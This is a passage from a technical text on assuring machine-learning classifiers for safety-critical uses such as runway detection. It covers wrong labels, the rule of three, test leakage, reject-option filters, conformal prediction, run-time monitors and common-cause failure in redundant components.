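The simplest response to a suspected wrong label is to remove the example. Pickler and colleagues note that this can help even when detection is imperfect, because keeping wrong labels often does more harm than losing data. But removal is permanent, and it affects rare cases most.

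An engineer can instead replace the label with the model's own answer. This removes the error and keeps the example if the model is right, but adds a new wrong label if it is wrong, which can do more damage than a missing example. On the line, relabelling the correctly labelled example at 4 moved the boundary by 3, while removing it moved the boundary by 1. It is safer to discard the label, keep the image, and use a training method that can learn from unlabelled images. This preserves the information that such images exist, though the network has to infer what they show.

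Down-weighting keeps the example and its label but reduces its effect on the average loss. With a weight of 0.1, a loss of 2.3 counts as 0.23. The engineer doesn't have to decide whether the label is right, but a useful rare example loses as much weight as a mislabeled one that looks equally suspicious. A large network may also fit the example completely despite its low weight.

Of these responses, only human review adds new information about the label. It also changes which voting rule is better, because a correct example that the filter marks takes some of a reviewer's time but stays in the training set. In the land-cover data with 3.5% of the labels changed, a reviewer using the consensus filter would have to check about 9% of the examples to find 86% of the changed labels, while one using the majority filter would check 19% to find 95%. The extra work of using the majority filter seems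 worthwhile for a safety-critical system.

Reviewers need a clear definition of each category. RVL-CDIP had none, so Larson and Leach had to write their own criteria before judging any labels. Even then, they could assign a new category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 test pages with wrong or doubtful labels. They also found slightly more errors than in their earlier review of a sample (9.0% of the training pages compared with 8.1%, not counting pages that fit several categories), possibly because some errors only become apparent across many pages. For example, the original labels put some press releases under "news article" and others under "presentation".

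### The rule of three

Cleaning the training data may improve a classifier, but engineers need a held-out test set to estimate how often it will be wrong. Even if the classifier makes no mistakes on n test cases, its true error rate could still be above zero, because the test set may happen to contain none of the cases it gets wrong.

If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

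(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, engineers who test a classifier on n held-out cases and find no mistakes can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. With 300 cases, that bound is about 1%. To support a bound of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 cases. If the classifier makes one mistake, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so they would need about 47,000.

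Testing alone cannot show that critical aircraft functions meet their required failure rates. For large airliners, the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The usual target for a "Hazardous" failure is less than one in 10 million hours, which would still take about 3,400 years. These targets apply to a whole aircraft function. A classifier within it could have a higher error rate if other components caught its mistakes, but engineers would then have to show that those components don't fail on the same cases.

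The rule also assumes that the test cases are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases the classifier will be used on, that their labels are correct, and that the engineers finalized the model before they saw any test results. Real tests often violate at least one of these conditions.

### Related images and leaked images

A camera that takes ten images a second collects 30,000 images in 50 minutes, but consecutive images are almost the same. If the detector is right on one, it will probably be right on the next, so the second image adds little evidence.

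LARD's synthetic test images come from 79 runways, with about 28 images of each, or roughly 2,200 in all. If a detector made no mistakes on them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.14% on its error rate, treating every image as independent. But if a detector that works on one image of a runway nearly always works on the others, there are effectively only 79 independent cases, and the bound is 3.8%. The right bound is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of cases as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of images, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With ρ = 0.5, LARD's 2,200 images are equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the bound is about 2%.

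Test images can also be related to training images. This leakage lets a network score well by remembering what it has already seen. Ilyas and colleagues looked for leakage in CIFAR-10 by taking the ten training images with the largest positive effect on each test image, then asking people whether any of them showed the same scene. For roughly 10% of the test images, more than half the annotators said yes. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found near-duplicates for as many as 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100. One network's error rate was about ten times lower on the near-duplicates than on the other images. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found shared images in every dataset it examined, with total leakage of up to 10%.

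Leakage of 10% has a limited effect on the measured error rate, which would still be 90% of the rate on the other images if a network made no mistakes on the leaked ones. But Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages in RVL-CDIP had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set, including forms that differed only in how they were filled in. The true figure is probably higher, because their search found only 83% of the matching pairs in a sample they had checked by hand.

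When Larson and Leach removed these pages from the test set, LayoutLMv3's error rate rose from 5.2% to 7.0%. Image models that had never trained on RVL-CDIP hardly lost accuracy on the remaining pages, and most gained, which suggests that those pages were not harder. Splitting the data again at random would not help, because the duplicates occur throughout the collection. The validation set had almost the same rate of overlap as the test set.

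### Wrong labels in the test set

A wrong test label can make a correct answer look like a mistake. If 1 in 1,000 test labels is wrong, a perfect classifier tested on 30,000 cases would appear to make 30 mistakes. Someone would have to examine each one before using the rule of three to bound the error rate at 1 in 10,000.

A wrong test label can also hide a mistake, because if the classifier learned the same error from its training data, the test counts its answer as correct. The best reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, but about 10.5% of the labels are wrong, so a model can only score this highly by reproducing most of the wrong labels. When Larson and Leach corrected the test labels, most of the models they had trained scored higher, but LayoutLMv3's accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points.

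Testers who examine only the cases where the classifier disagrees with the label will make the classifier look better than it is, because they will correct the wrong labels that count against it but miss the wrong labels that match its errors. To get an unbiased estimate of its accuracy, they also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

### Using a test set more than once

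Suppose a team tests 100 models on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best. If every model has a true error rate of 5% and their mistakes are unrelated, the best will have a measured error rate of about 3.3% by luck alone. Models trained on the same data share many mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the best model's measured error rate is still likely to be lower than its true rate. Luck probably also explains part of the result for the best of the 50 networks that Lockfisch and colleagues trained on CT scans.

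If the team decides in advance to test k models, it can account for choosing among them by replacing 3/n with ln(k/0.05)/n. For 100 models this gives 7.6/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 would need 76,000 cases without a mistake instead of 30,000.

No such simple correction exists once developers change the model in response to its mistakes on the test. They might collect training images similar to the ones the model got wrong, retrain it, and find that it now passes the same test. The model may well be better, but the test images have influenced its training, so the rule of three no longer applies. The developers need new images for the final test.

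### Small groups hidden by the average

A bound on the overall error rate only loosely limits the error rate for a group that makes up a small part of the test set. Willemsen and Eyer (2005), in *A study of supervised classification of Hipparcos variable stars*, trained a classifier to sort stars of changing brightness into 18 classes. It was right on 62% of 1,071 stars that it had not trained on. It correctly classified 63 of 64 stars in one class and none of 18 in another.

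Some classes were too small to support any firm conclusion. One had only seven stars, of which the classifier got four right. Even if it had got all seven right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for that class would have been 35%. (For so few cases, the exact formula is needed instead of 3/n.)

Engineers would need about 300 independent images of each of LARD's 79 test runways, or nearly 24,000 in total, to show that a runway detector is wrong on less than 1% of images at each runway. The images would have to vary in weather, time of day and approach. Even then, the engineers could report results only for groups they had recorded. If nobody noted which runways lie in shadow, for example, they couldn't calculate an error rate for shadowed runways.

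### Making a test independent

When a dataset is split at random, the training and test examples still come from the same source. Nearly every page in RVL-CDIP has an identification code stamped on it during lawsuits, and pages with similar codes tend to be of the same type. Larson and Leach trained a classifier on the codes alone, and it was right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the accuracy of their image models by 3.1 to 4.8 percentage points. An ordinary held-out test could not reveal this dependence, because the test pages had the same kind of codes. Testers can avoid such problems by collecting their own test data from a different source.

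Brodley and Friedl warn that if the same process produced all the labels, a classifier may do well on a test because it has learned the process's systematic errors. Using separate labellers for the training and test sets guards against this. For example, if the program that labels LARD's synthetic images had a fault in its geometry, the labels in both sets would be wrong in the same way. Someone who marked the corners by hand on a sample of test images could catch the error. Separate labellers help less if they follow the same ambiguous instructions.

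When all the data comes from one collection, engineers should split it so that anything the classifier might recognise, such as a particular runway or patient, appears in only the training set or only the test set. Dario and colleagues divided their images by runway for this reason. In medicine, keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split prevents the classifier from scoring well on the test by recognising patients, but it can still rely on the quirks of a hospital's scanner. If other hospitals will use the classifier, the test set should come from hospitals that contributed no training data.

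It also helps if different people build the model and prepare the test, as in EASA's example system. An independent tester can decide how many cases to use and what counts as a mistake before seeing any results, and can record how often the developers have used the test set. But independence doesn't improve the data. A tester from another company who used RVL-CDIP's own test set would still have the duplicates, the codes and the wrong labels.

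### When external data reversed a result

Larson and Leach illustrate what external testing can reveal, although they studied office documents, not a safety-critical system. They tested their models on 1,002 pages from other sources, which had no identification codes and no duplicates in the training set. The table shows the percentage of pages classified correctly by four of the 13 models they trained.

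| Model | RVL-CDIP test set | Pages from other sources | Pages from other sources, after training on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 (image, text and layout) | 94.8 | 83.7 | 97.2 |
| LayoutLM (an earlier version) | 93.4 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
| RoBERTa (text only) | 92.5 | 88.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier on word frequencies | 88.9 | 84.6 | 85.7 |

LayoutLMv3 was the best of the 13 classifiers on the RVL-CDIP test set but only sixth on the other pages. There it did worse than the simple linear classifier, which was second from last on the RVL-CDIP test set. Most of LayoutLMv3's mistakes were on handwritten pages. It classified only 16% to 31% of the handwritten pages correctly, depending on the training run.

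The main cause was wrong labels in the training set. After Larson and Leach corrected the labels or removed the pages they could not correct, LayoutLMv3 classified 93% of the handwritten pages correctly and had one of the highest accuracies of the 13 on the external pages. Its overall accuracy on the external pages rose by about 13 percentage points, but on RVL-CDIP's own test set, also with corrected labels, it rose by only 2.7. Most of the harm from the wrong labels therefore did not show up in the internal test.

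The size of the drop depends partly on the mix of external pages, since 17.6% of them were handwritten. If each category counts equally, LayoutLMv3's accuracy on the external pages before the correction was 90.0%, third behind LayoutLM and RoBERTa.

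## Filters that accept or reject outputs in operation

Testing before release estimates how often a classifier will be wrong, but not which answers will be wrong. Filters in operation try to identify those answers from indirect signs of error. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 publications, names a change in the mix of inputs as one such sign.

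### A threshold on the score

The simplest filter rejects any answer whose score is below a threshold. If the scores are true probabilities, Chow's rule gives the best threshold, which depends on c, the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for a wrong answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two categories. If p is the probability that a box contains a runway and c is 0.2, the system answers "runway" when p is above 0.8, answers "not runway" when p is below 0.2, and rejects the box otherwise. If c is 0.5 or more, rejecting a box never reduces the expected penalty, because the likelier of the two answers is wrong at most half the time.

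Some mistakes on a landing approach are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a more general rule, which is to calculate the expected loss for each answer and reject if even the lowest is greater than the loss for rejecting. Suppose the loss is 20 for reporting a runway that isn't there, 1 for missing a runway and 0.5 for rejecting. If p is the probability that there is a runway, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for answering "runway" and p for answering "not runway". The system should answer "runway" only when p is above 0.975 and "not runway" only when p is below 0.5.

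The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere, since only their position relative to these two thresholds matters. But if a network gives a score of 0.98 to boxes that contain a runway only 90% of the time, the filter accepts them as runways at an expected loss of 2 each, four times the loss from rejecting them.

### Risk-coverage curves and overconfidence

The harm from a mistake is hard to quantify, so engineers often look at every possible threshold before choosing one. They sort held-out cases by score and accept them one at a time, starting with the highest. After each case they record the coverage and the risk, which is the error rate among the accepted cases. Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) summarises the curve by the area under it, where a smaller area is better.

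Suppose ten answers, sorted from highest to lowest score, are right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, right and wrong. Accepting all ten gives an error rate of 30%. Accepting the top six lowers it to 17%, but accepting only the top three raises it to 33%, because the third answer is wrong. A perfect ranking would put the three mistakes last, allowing 70% coverage with no errors.

Real networks can rank their answers fairly well by how likely they are to be right, at least on familiar data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment in which a network classified 60% of the ImageNet images it was shown and declined to answer the rest. For 2% of the images it classified, the right category was not among its five best guesses.

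An overconfident network may give scores that are too high but still in the right order. Engineers can correct this by measuring the error rate on held-out data and raising the threshold. The problem is more serious if some wrong answers score higher than right ones, because no threshold can separate them. A memorised wrong label can cause this.

Correcting the scores afterwards does little to improve which outputs a filter accepts. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) explain in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that if a correction preserves the order of the scores, the filter accepts the same cases at each level of coverage. The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant and can change the order slightly. In their tests on CIFAR-100, it brought the scores closer to the true probabilities but hardly improved the trade-off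 between accuracy and coverage. Averaging the outputs of five networks improved the trade-off the most, because averaging can change which answers rank highest.

They also tested networks on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a different hospital system. The results fell further below a perfect ranking as the images became less like the training data. The threshold is therefore less reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where a filter is most needed.

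*TRIM* (2026), which concerns monitors for driving, points out a further problem with object detectors. A detector that misses an object may produce no candidate box for it, so there is no score to compare with a threshold.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the threshold that comes with a guarantee. The system produces a set of categories instead of a single answer, and the guarantee concerns how often this set contains the right one. The procedure has five steps:

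1. Set aside n labelled calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a calibration score, such as 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the correct category. A high score means that the network did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the quantile q.
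4. For a new case, put every category with a probability of at least 1 − q into the prediction set.
5. To use the method as a filter, accept the answer if the set contains exactly one category, and reject it otherwise.

With 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.7, the set includes every category with a probability of at least 0.3. A box with a 90% probability of "runway" gets a set with one category, so the filter accepts it. A box with a 60% probability gets both categories, so the filter rejects it. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes set size as an intuitive signal of this kind.

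The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that they are equally likely to have arrived in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions. It has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the set contains the right category. The guarantee holds even for a bad network, but a bad network tends to produce larger sets.

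The 90% is an average over all cases, including those the filter rejects. Suppose the system processes 1,000 boxes and 100 of the sets miss the right category. If the filter rejects 400 boxes because their sets contain both categories, none of those sets can be a miss. All 100 misses are therefore among the 600 accepted boxes, so the error rate on accepted answers is 16.7%, not 10%.

The guarantee is an average over cases, so, as with average accuracy, a system could meet it and still fail on every image of some runways. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 19 calibration cases, the true rate for one set typically differs from 90% by six or seven percentage points, and with 1,000 cases it differs by about one point.

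The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. For example, calibration images taken in clear daylight are not exchangeable with images taken in fog. Related images, such as several of the same runway, weaken the guarantee just as they weaken the rule of three. If the calibration labels are wrong, the guarantee covers the labels an annotator would have recorded, not necessarily the true categories.

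Very low miss rates require a lot of calibration data. For a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the procedure needs at least 9,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the position in step 3 is past the end of the list, so the set must include every category and the filter rejects every output.

Conformal prediction also can't correct a bad ranking. In the example with two categories, the filter accepts a box exactly when the more likely category has a probability above 0.7. This is still a score threshold, although a more carefully chosen one, so the filter accepts a wrong answer with a score of 0.99.

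### Three kinds of run-time monitor

Filters can use more than the score. Dario and colleagues divide run-time monitors into three kinds and built one of each for their runway detector.

A **conditions monitor** checks whether the system is within its operational design domain. In the runway system, it compares six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude with fixed limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees. It rejects the image if any measurement is outside its limits and otherwise accepts it, even if the image was taken in fog. An advantage of such rules is that engineers can verify and certify them.

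An **input monitor** checks for out-of-distribution images. It calculates each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges. Dario and colleagues fitted a curve to the distribution of each property in the training images and marked off the extreme values, such as the most unusual 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values is extreme. It doesn't check what the image shows, so it would accept a normally lit picture of a taxiway that looks like a runway if the other values were also ordinary.

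An **internal monitor** checks the values inside the network. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer before the output for every correct detection in the training set. They sorted these sets of values into groups and, for each group, found the range of each value. In operation, the monitor rejects a detection if its values don't fit the ranges of any group. For example, if a group's ranges are 2 to 5 for one value and 0 to 1 for another, a detection with values of 3 and 0.5 fits that group, but one with 3 and 4 does not. The monitor accepts a wrong detection if its internal values resemble those of correct ones.

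This third kind also includes score thresholds, conformal prediction, ensembles that abstain, and checks that the predicted box moves smoothly from frame to frame.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) compares filters that share nothing with the classifier to filters that use its output. A fully separate filter works with any classifier and makes it clear why the system did or did not answer, but it can't learn from the classifier's mistakes. A filter that uses the classifier's output can learn from them, but it is only as good as the measure of confidence it gets from the classifier.

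### The runway-detection experiment

Dario and colleagues adapted a small pretrained detector, YOLOv5-n, to 6,410 images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one. The three monitors worked in series, so an image had to pass all of them.

They evaluated the monitors with three measures. With n test images, these are:

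safety gain = (number of images where the detector is wrong and the monitor rejects) / n

residual hazard = (number where the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts) / n

availability cost = (number where the detector is right and the monitor rejects) / n

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the detector's error rate. The last two columns of the table follow from the other three.

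| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 19.5% |
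| Conditions and internal | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 17.6% |
| Input and internal | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they rejected 41% of the images to do so, and the classifier had misclassified only about a quarter of those. Rejecting 41% of the images at random would have cut the residual hazard to about 0.120. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%, while the share of all images that the system classified correctly fell from 80% to 49%.

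The internal monitor was the most selective. About 38% of the images it rejected were errors, compared with 22% for the conditions monitor and 21% for the input monitor. Random rejection would be expected to give 20.2%, barely below those last two figures. On its own, the internal monitor lowered the error rate among accepted images almost as much as all three monitors together, while reducing availability by about a fifth as much.

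Dario and colleagues note that the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other. The result shows that the monitors overlap little, but not that each one finds a different kind of error. Three monitors that each rejected images at random would produce much the same pattern, because they would mostly reject different images.

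The table may overstate how much the conditions monitor reduces availability. The test set includes images taken from outside the permitted approach path, and measured availability falls each time the monitor rejects one that the detector handled correctly. An aircraft on a normal approach would stay within the permitted path, so the monitor would reject far fewer images in service.

The measures also count all errors equally, although a missing box is easier to notice than a wrong one. The published precision and recall imply that the detector reported only about 1,990 boxes, so at least about 220 of the 2,212 images had no box. As described, the internal monitor checks reported boxes, so it would have had nothing to check in these images. But a runway is always in view within the stated conditions, so the system could treat an empty output as a rejection.

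Readers have reason to be somewhat cautious about small differences in the table. The detector found 78.1% of the runways, so it must have been wrong on at least 21.9% of the images, but the published error rate is 20.2%. Dario and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. They acknowledge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

### Rejecting almost everything

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, and tested the input and internal monitors on all 15 sets. The table shows percentages for six of these sets, calculated from the published results. A dash means that the monitor accepted fewer than 1% of the images.

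| Corruption | Error rate without monitors | Rejected by the input monitor | Error rate among images it accepted | Rejected by the internal monitor | Error rate among images it accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, large | 60.5 | 100 | – | 30.2 | 57.4 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1 | 100 | – | 21.0 | 41.4 |
| Fog, large | 29.3 | 94.7 | 23 | 17.0 | 25.7 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 19.4 | 40.6 | 17.0 | 39.3 |
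| Gaussian noise, small | 31.9 | 99.8 | – | 15.3 | 33.1 |
| Gaussian noise, large | 81.6 | 100 | – | 13.2 | 88.6 |

The input monitor reduced the residual hazard to 0.005 or less on seven of the 15 sets, but only by rejecting at least 98% of the images in each. Any monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero. Rejecting nearly every image is the right response to large Gaussian noise, where the detector was wrong on 82% of the images. With small Gaussian noise, however, the detector was right on 68% of the images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of these correct answers. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That may be true of sensor noise, but fog is common at many airports.

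Frosted blur, by contrast, changed the four image properties so little that the input monitor rejected only 19% of the medium set, about the same share as for clean images. The detector's error rate was slightly higher on the accepted images than on the whole set. Similarly, with Gaussian noise, the internal monitor was less likely to reject the detector's wrong answers than its right ones.

### From single images to whole journeys

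Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) introduced the three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* and warn that scoring a monitor on single images can make it look much better than it is. They simulated a car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian, and ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare or noise in the images. The monitor checked the contrast of each image and looked for detection boxes that appeared suddenly. If it rejected an image, the car stopped and the run ended.

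The monitor did well on individual images, with a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%. Driving time fell so much mainly because one false alarm is enough to stop the car. If a monitor wrongly rejects 6.5% of images at random, the chance of getting through 50 images without a false alarm is about 3%. Real false alarms tend to come in clusters, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but a low rate of false alarms per image can still greatly reduce how much the car drives.

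Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that helps a drone choose a place for an emergency landing. Its safety gain was 0.805 when they scored each candidate site separately, but only 0.108 when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can itself be a hazard, because it can leave the drone with only worse ones. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) has since used the same three measures for a driving monitor, and likewise counts unnecessary interventions as a loss of availability.

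### Training a monitor on the detector's failures

The runway experiment used one small detector and fairly simple monitors, so its results may not apply to better detectors and monitors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) tested a more elaborate monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They used the detector YOLOv8l to detect people in photographs from COCO, a large public collection. They labelled each image "unsafe" if the detector missed at least one person and "safe" otherwise, and trained the monitor to predict this label.

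The monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image by DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. Training makes the angle small for safe images and large for unsafe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the threshold using separate images, for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

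Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test images. In the images that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of the people. Three tests for out-of-distribution inputs, applied to the same detector, raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. These tests failed for the same reason as the input monitor in the runway experiment. An image can closely resemble the training images and still cause a mistake, because people who are small, partly hidden or in a crowd appear in ordinary photographs.

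The failure labels helped but weren't enough on their own. A monitor that learned from the same labels but used only DINO's description reached 69.1%. A good monitor seems to need information from inside the detector as well as examples of its failures.

The improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested the monitor on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs in bad weather. Without a monitor, the detector found 29.1% of the people on average, compared with 34.2% in the images the monitor accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% on such images too in their conclusion, but their results table does not support this. In bad weather, the condition most relevant to vehicles, the detection rate rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, one of the out-of-distribution tests did better than the trained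 monitor (34.1% compared with 29.5%).

These figures are also hard to compare with the runway results, because they cover only the images that the monitor accepted and don't show how many it rejected. If the monitor works, it must have rejected many, since the detector missed more than a third of the people. In the accepted images, the detector still missed about 15% of the people.

An earlier test by Guerin and colleagues shows that a monitor with access to a network's internal values isn't necessarily useful. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images, some with altered brightness. One monitor rejected images that produced unusual values inside the network. The network had misclassified about 32% of the rejected images, which was also its error rate on all the images, so the monitor did no better than random rejection. Another monitor used values from a separate network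 trained to reproduce images. About 38% of the images it rejected were misclassified, but it rejected nearly half of all the images.

The evidence therefore favours monitors trained on a detector's actual failures, at least for familiar kinds of images. When conditions change, these monitors lose much of their advantage. Tests on the input can catch some changes that the monitors miss, but they also reject many correct answers.

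### How monitors depend on their own examples

Most monitors also learn from examples, so missing or wrong examples can affect them just as they affect classifiers. The conditions monitor is the exception, since people write its rules. It can still fail if its sensors are wrong or people chose bad limits.

The input monitor's cut-offs depend on the most unusual training images. The most extreme 1% of the 6,410 training images is about 64, while each of the 22 runways contributed about 290 on average. One runway in an unusually bright desert could therefore supply nearly all the images that determine the upper limit for brightness. Without that runway in the training set, the monitor might reject every image of a similar runway.

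The results suggest that 22 runways were too few. If the monitor excluded the highest and lowest 1% of values for each of four unrelated properties, it would reject about 8% of images similar to the training set. It rejected 19% of the clean test images. The comparison is rough, because Dario and colleagues give 1% only as an example and some of the test images were outside the operating conditions. Still, the new runways probably looked different from the training ones.

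The internal monitor can depend on a single image, because the lowest and highest values in a group define its range. If every image in a group has a value between 2 and 5 except for one with a value of 9, the monitor accepts values up to 9. Without that image, it would reject detections with values above 5. Similarly, the boundary of the classifier on a line of A and B examples depends on the examples nearest to it.

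Calibration also depends on particular examples. If five runways each supply 20% of the calibration images and the acceptable miss rate is 10%, the quantile that sets the threshold depends on the worst-scoring 10% of the images, which could all come from one difficult runway. Replacing that runway with an easier one could change the threshold for every airport.

Engineers can measure this dependence directly. For the input monitor, they could leave out each of the 22 runways in turn, recalculate the cut-offs, and count how many accept or reject decisions change on the test images. This would take 22 short calculations, which is much less computation than retraining a detector. If leaving out one runway changes many decisions, they need data from more runways like it.

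Wrong labels are harder to detect this way. Dario and colleagues built the internal monitor from detections that matched the training labels, so if a label is wrong and the detector has learned the error, its mistake counts as a correct detection. The monitor includes the internal values behind that mistake in its range of normal behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor would also learn to treat such an image as safe. Another limitation of their monitor is that it learned from the detector's failures on the detector's own training images. A detector usually does better on those than on new images, so the monitor's training may have included few examples of the mistakes that matter most in operation.

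## When the check and the classifier fail together

Engineers usually add a check hoping it will seldom fail on the same case as the classifier. If two components err independently, the chance that both err is the product of their error rates. Two runway detectors that are each wrong on 5% of images would then both be wrong on 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). In practice, components often fail on the same case for a shared reason, which engineers call common-cause failure. The chance that both fail can then be far higher than the product of their error rates.

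### Why separately built components fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how far the product of the separate failure probabilities can be from the true probability of joint failure. They were writing about N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and the system takes a majority vote. The mathematics applies equally well to separately trained networks.

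Some cases are harder than others. Let t be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular case. The teams don't communicate, so on that one case two versions fail independently, and both fail with probability t². Over all cases, the chance of a joint failure is the mean of t². The variance of t is the mean of t² minus the square of the mean, so

chance that both fail = (mean of t)² + variance of t

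The first term is the product we would get if the check and the classifier failed independently. The variance can't be negative, so the true chance that both fail is always at least as high as this product, and equals it only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose detectors fail with probability 0.01 on 90% of images and with probability 0.41 on the other 10%. Their mean error rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 5%. The chance that two of these detectors both fail is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or about 1.7%, which is nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. The correlation between their failures is about 0.3, where 0 means independence and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

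This is because one failure is evidence that the image is hard. In this example, 82% of a detector's failures occur on the hard images, so once the first detector has failed, the chance that the second also fails is about 34% instead of 5%.

Whether components fail independently depends on how much t varies across inputs, not on how low their failure rate is. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs in which about 99% of inputs never cause a failure and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote would need 17 of these programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, while the independence formula predicts that it would need only five.

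Adding versions can make a majority vote less reliable. If 60% of versions are wrong about an input (t = 0.6), a vote among three fails 65% of the time, and the chance of failure keeps rising towards 100% as more versions are added.

### Components that find different cases hard

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own t for each case, and the variance is replaced by the covariance between the two:

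chance that both fail = (mean of t for A) × (mean of t for B) + covariance

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Suppose the second detector also fails with probability 0.41 on 10% of images, but on a different 10%. The two detectors then fail together on about 0.09% of images, roughly a third of the rate expected if their failures were independent.

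It is hard to know in advance whether two methods have this property. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review both models and see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They cite one example of it, from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, and call it contrived. Still, if two equally reliable methods differ at all in which cases they are likely to get wrong, a pair that uses both should do better on average than a pair that uses only one.

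A second detector that uses a different method also has to be accurate enough. If it were wrong on 40% of images, regardless of how hard they are, it would fail independently of the first. But both would be wrong on 2% of images, more than the 1.7% for two similar detectors.

### The Knight-Leveson experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether people who work separately write programs that fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and it produced 241 yes-or-no results in the process.

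Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for a case differed from those of a reference program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such cases. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

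About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases. A shared university doesn't explain these mistakes, since all the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities.

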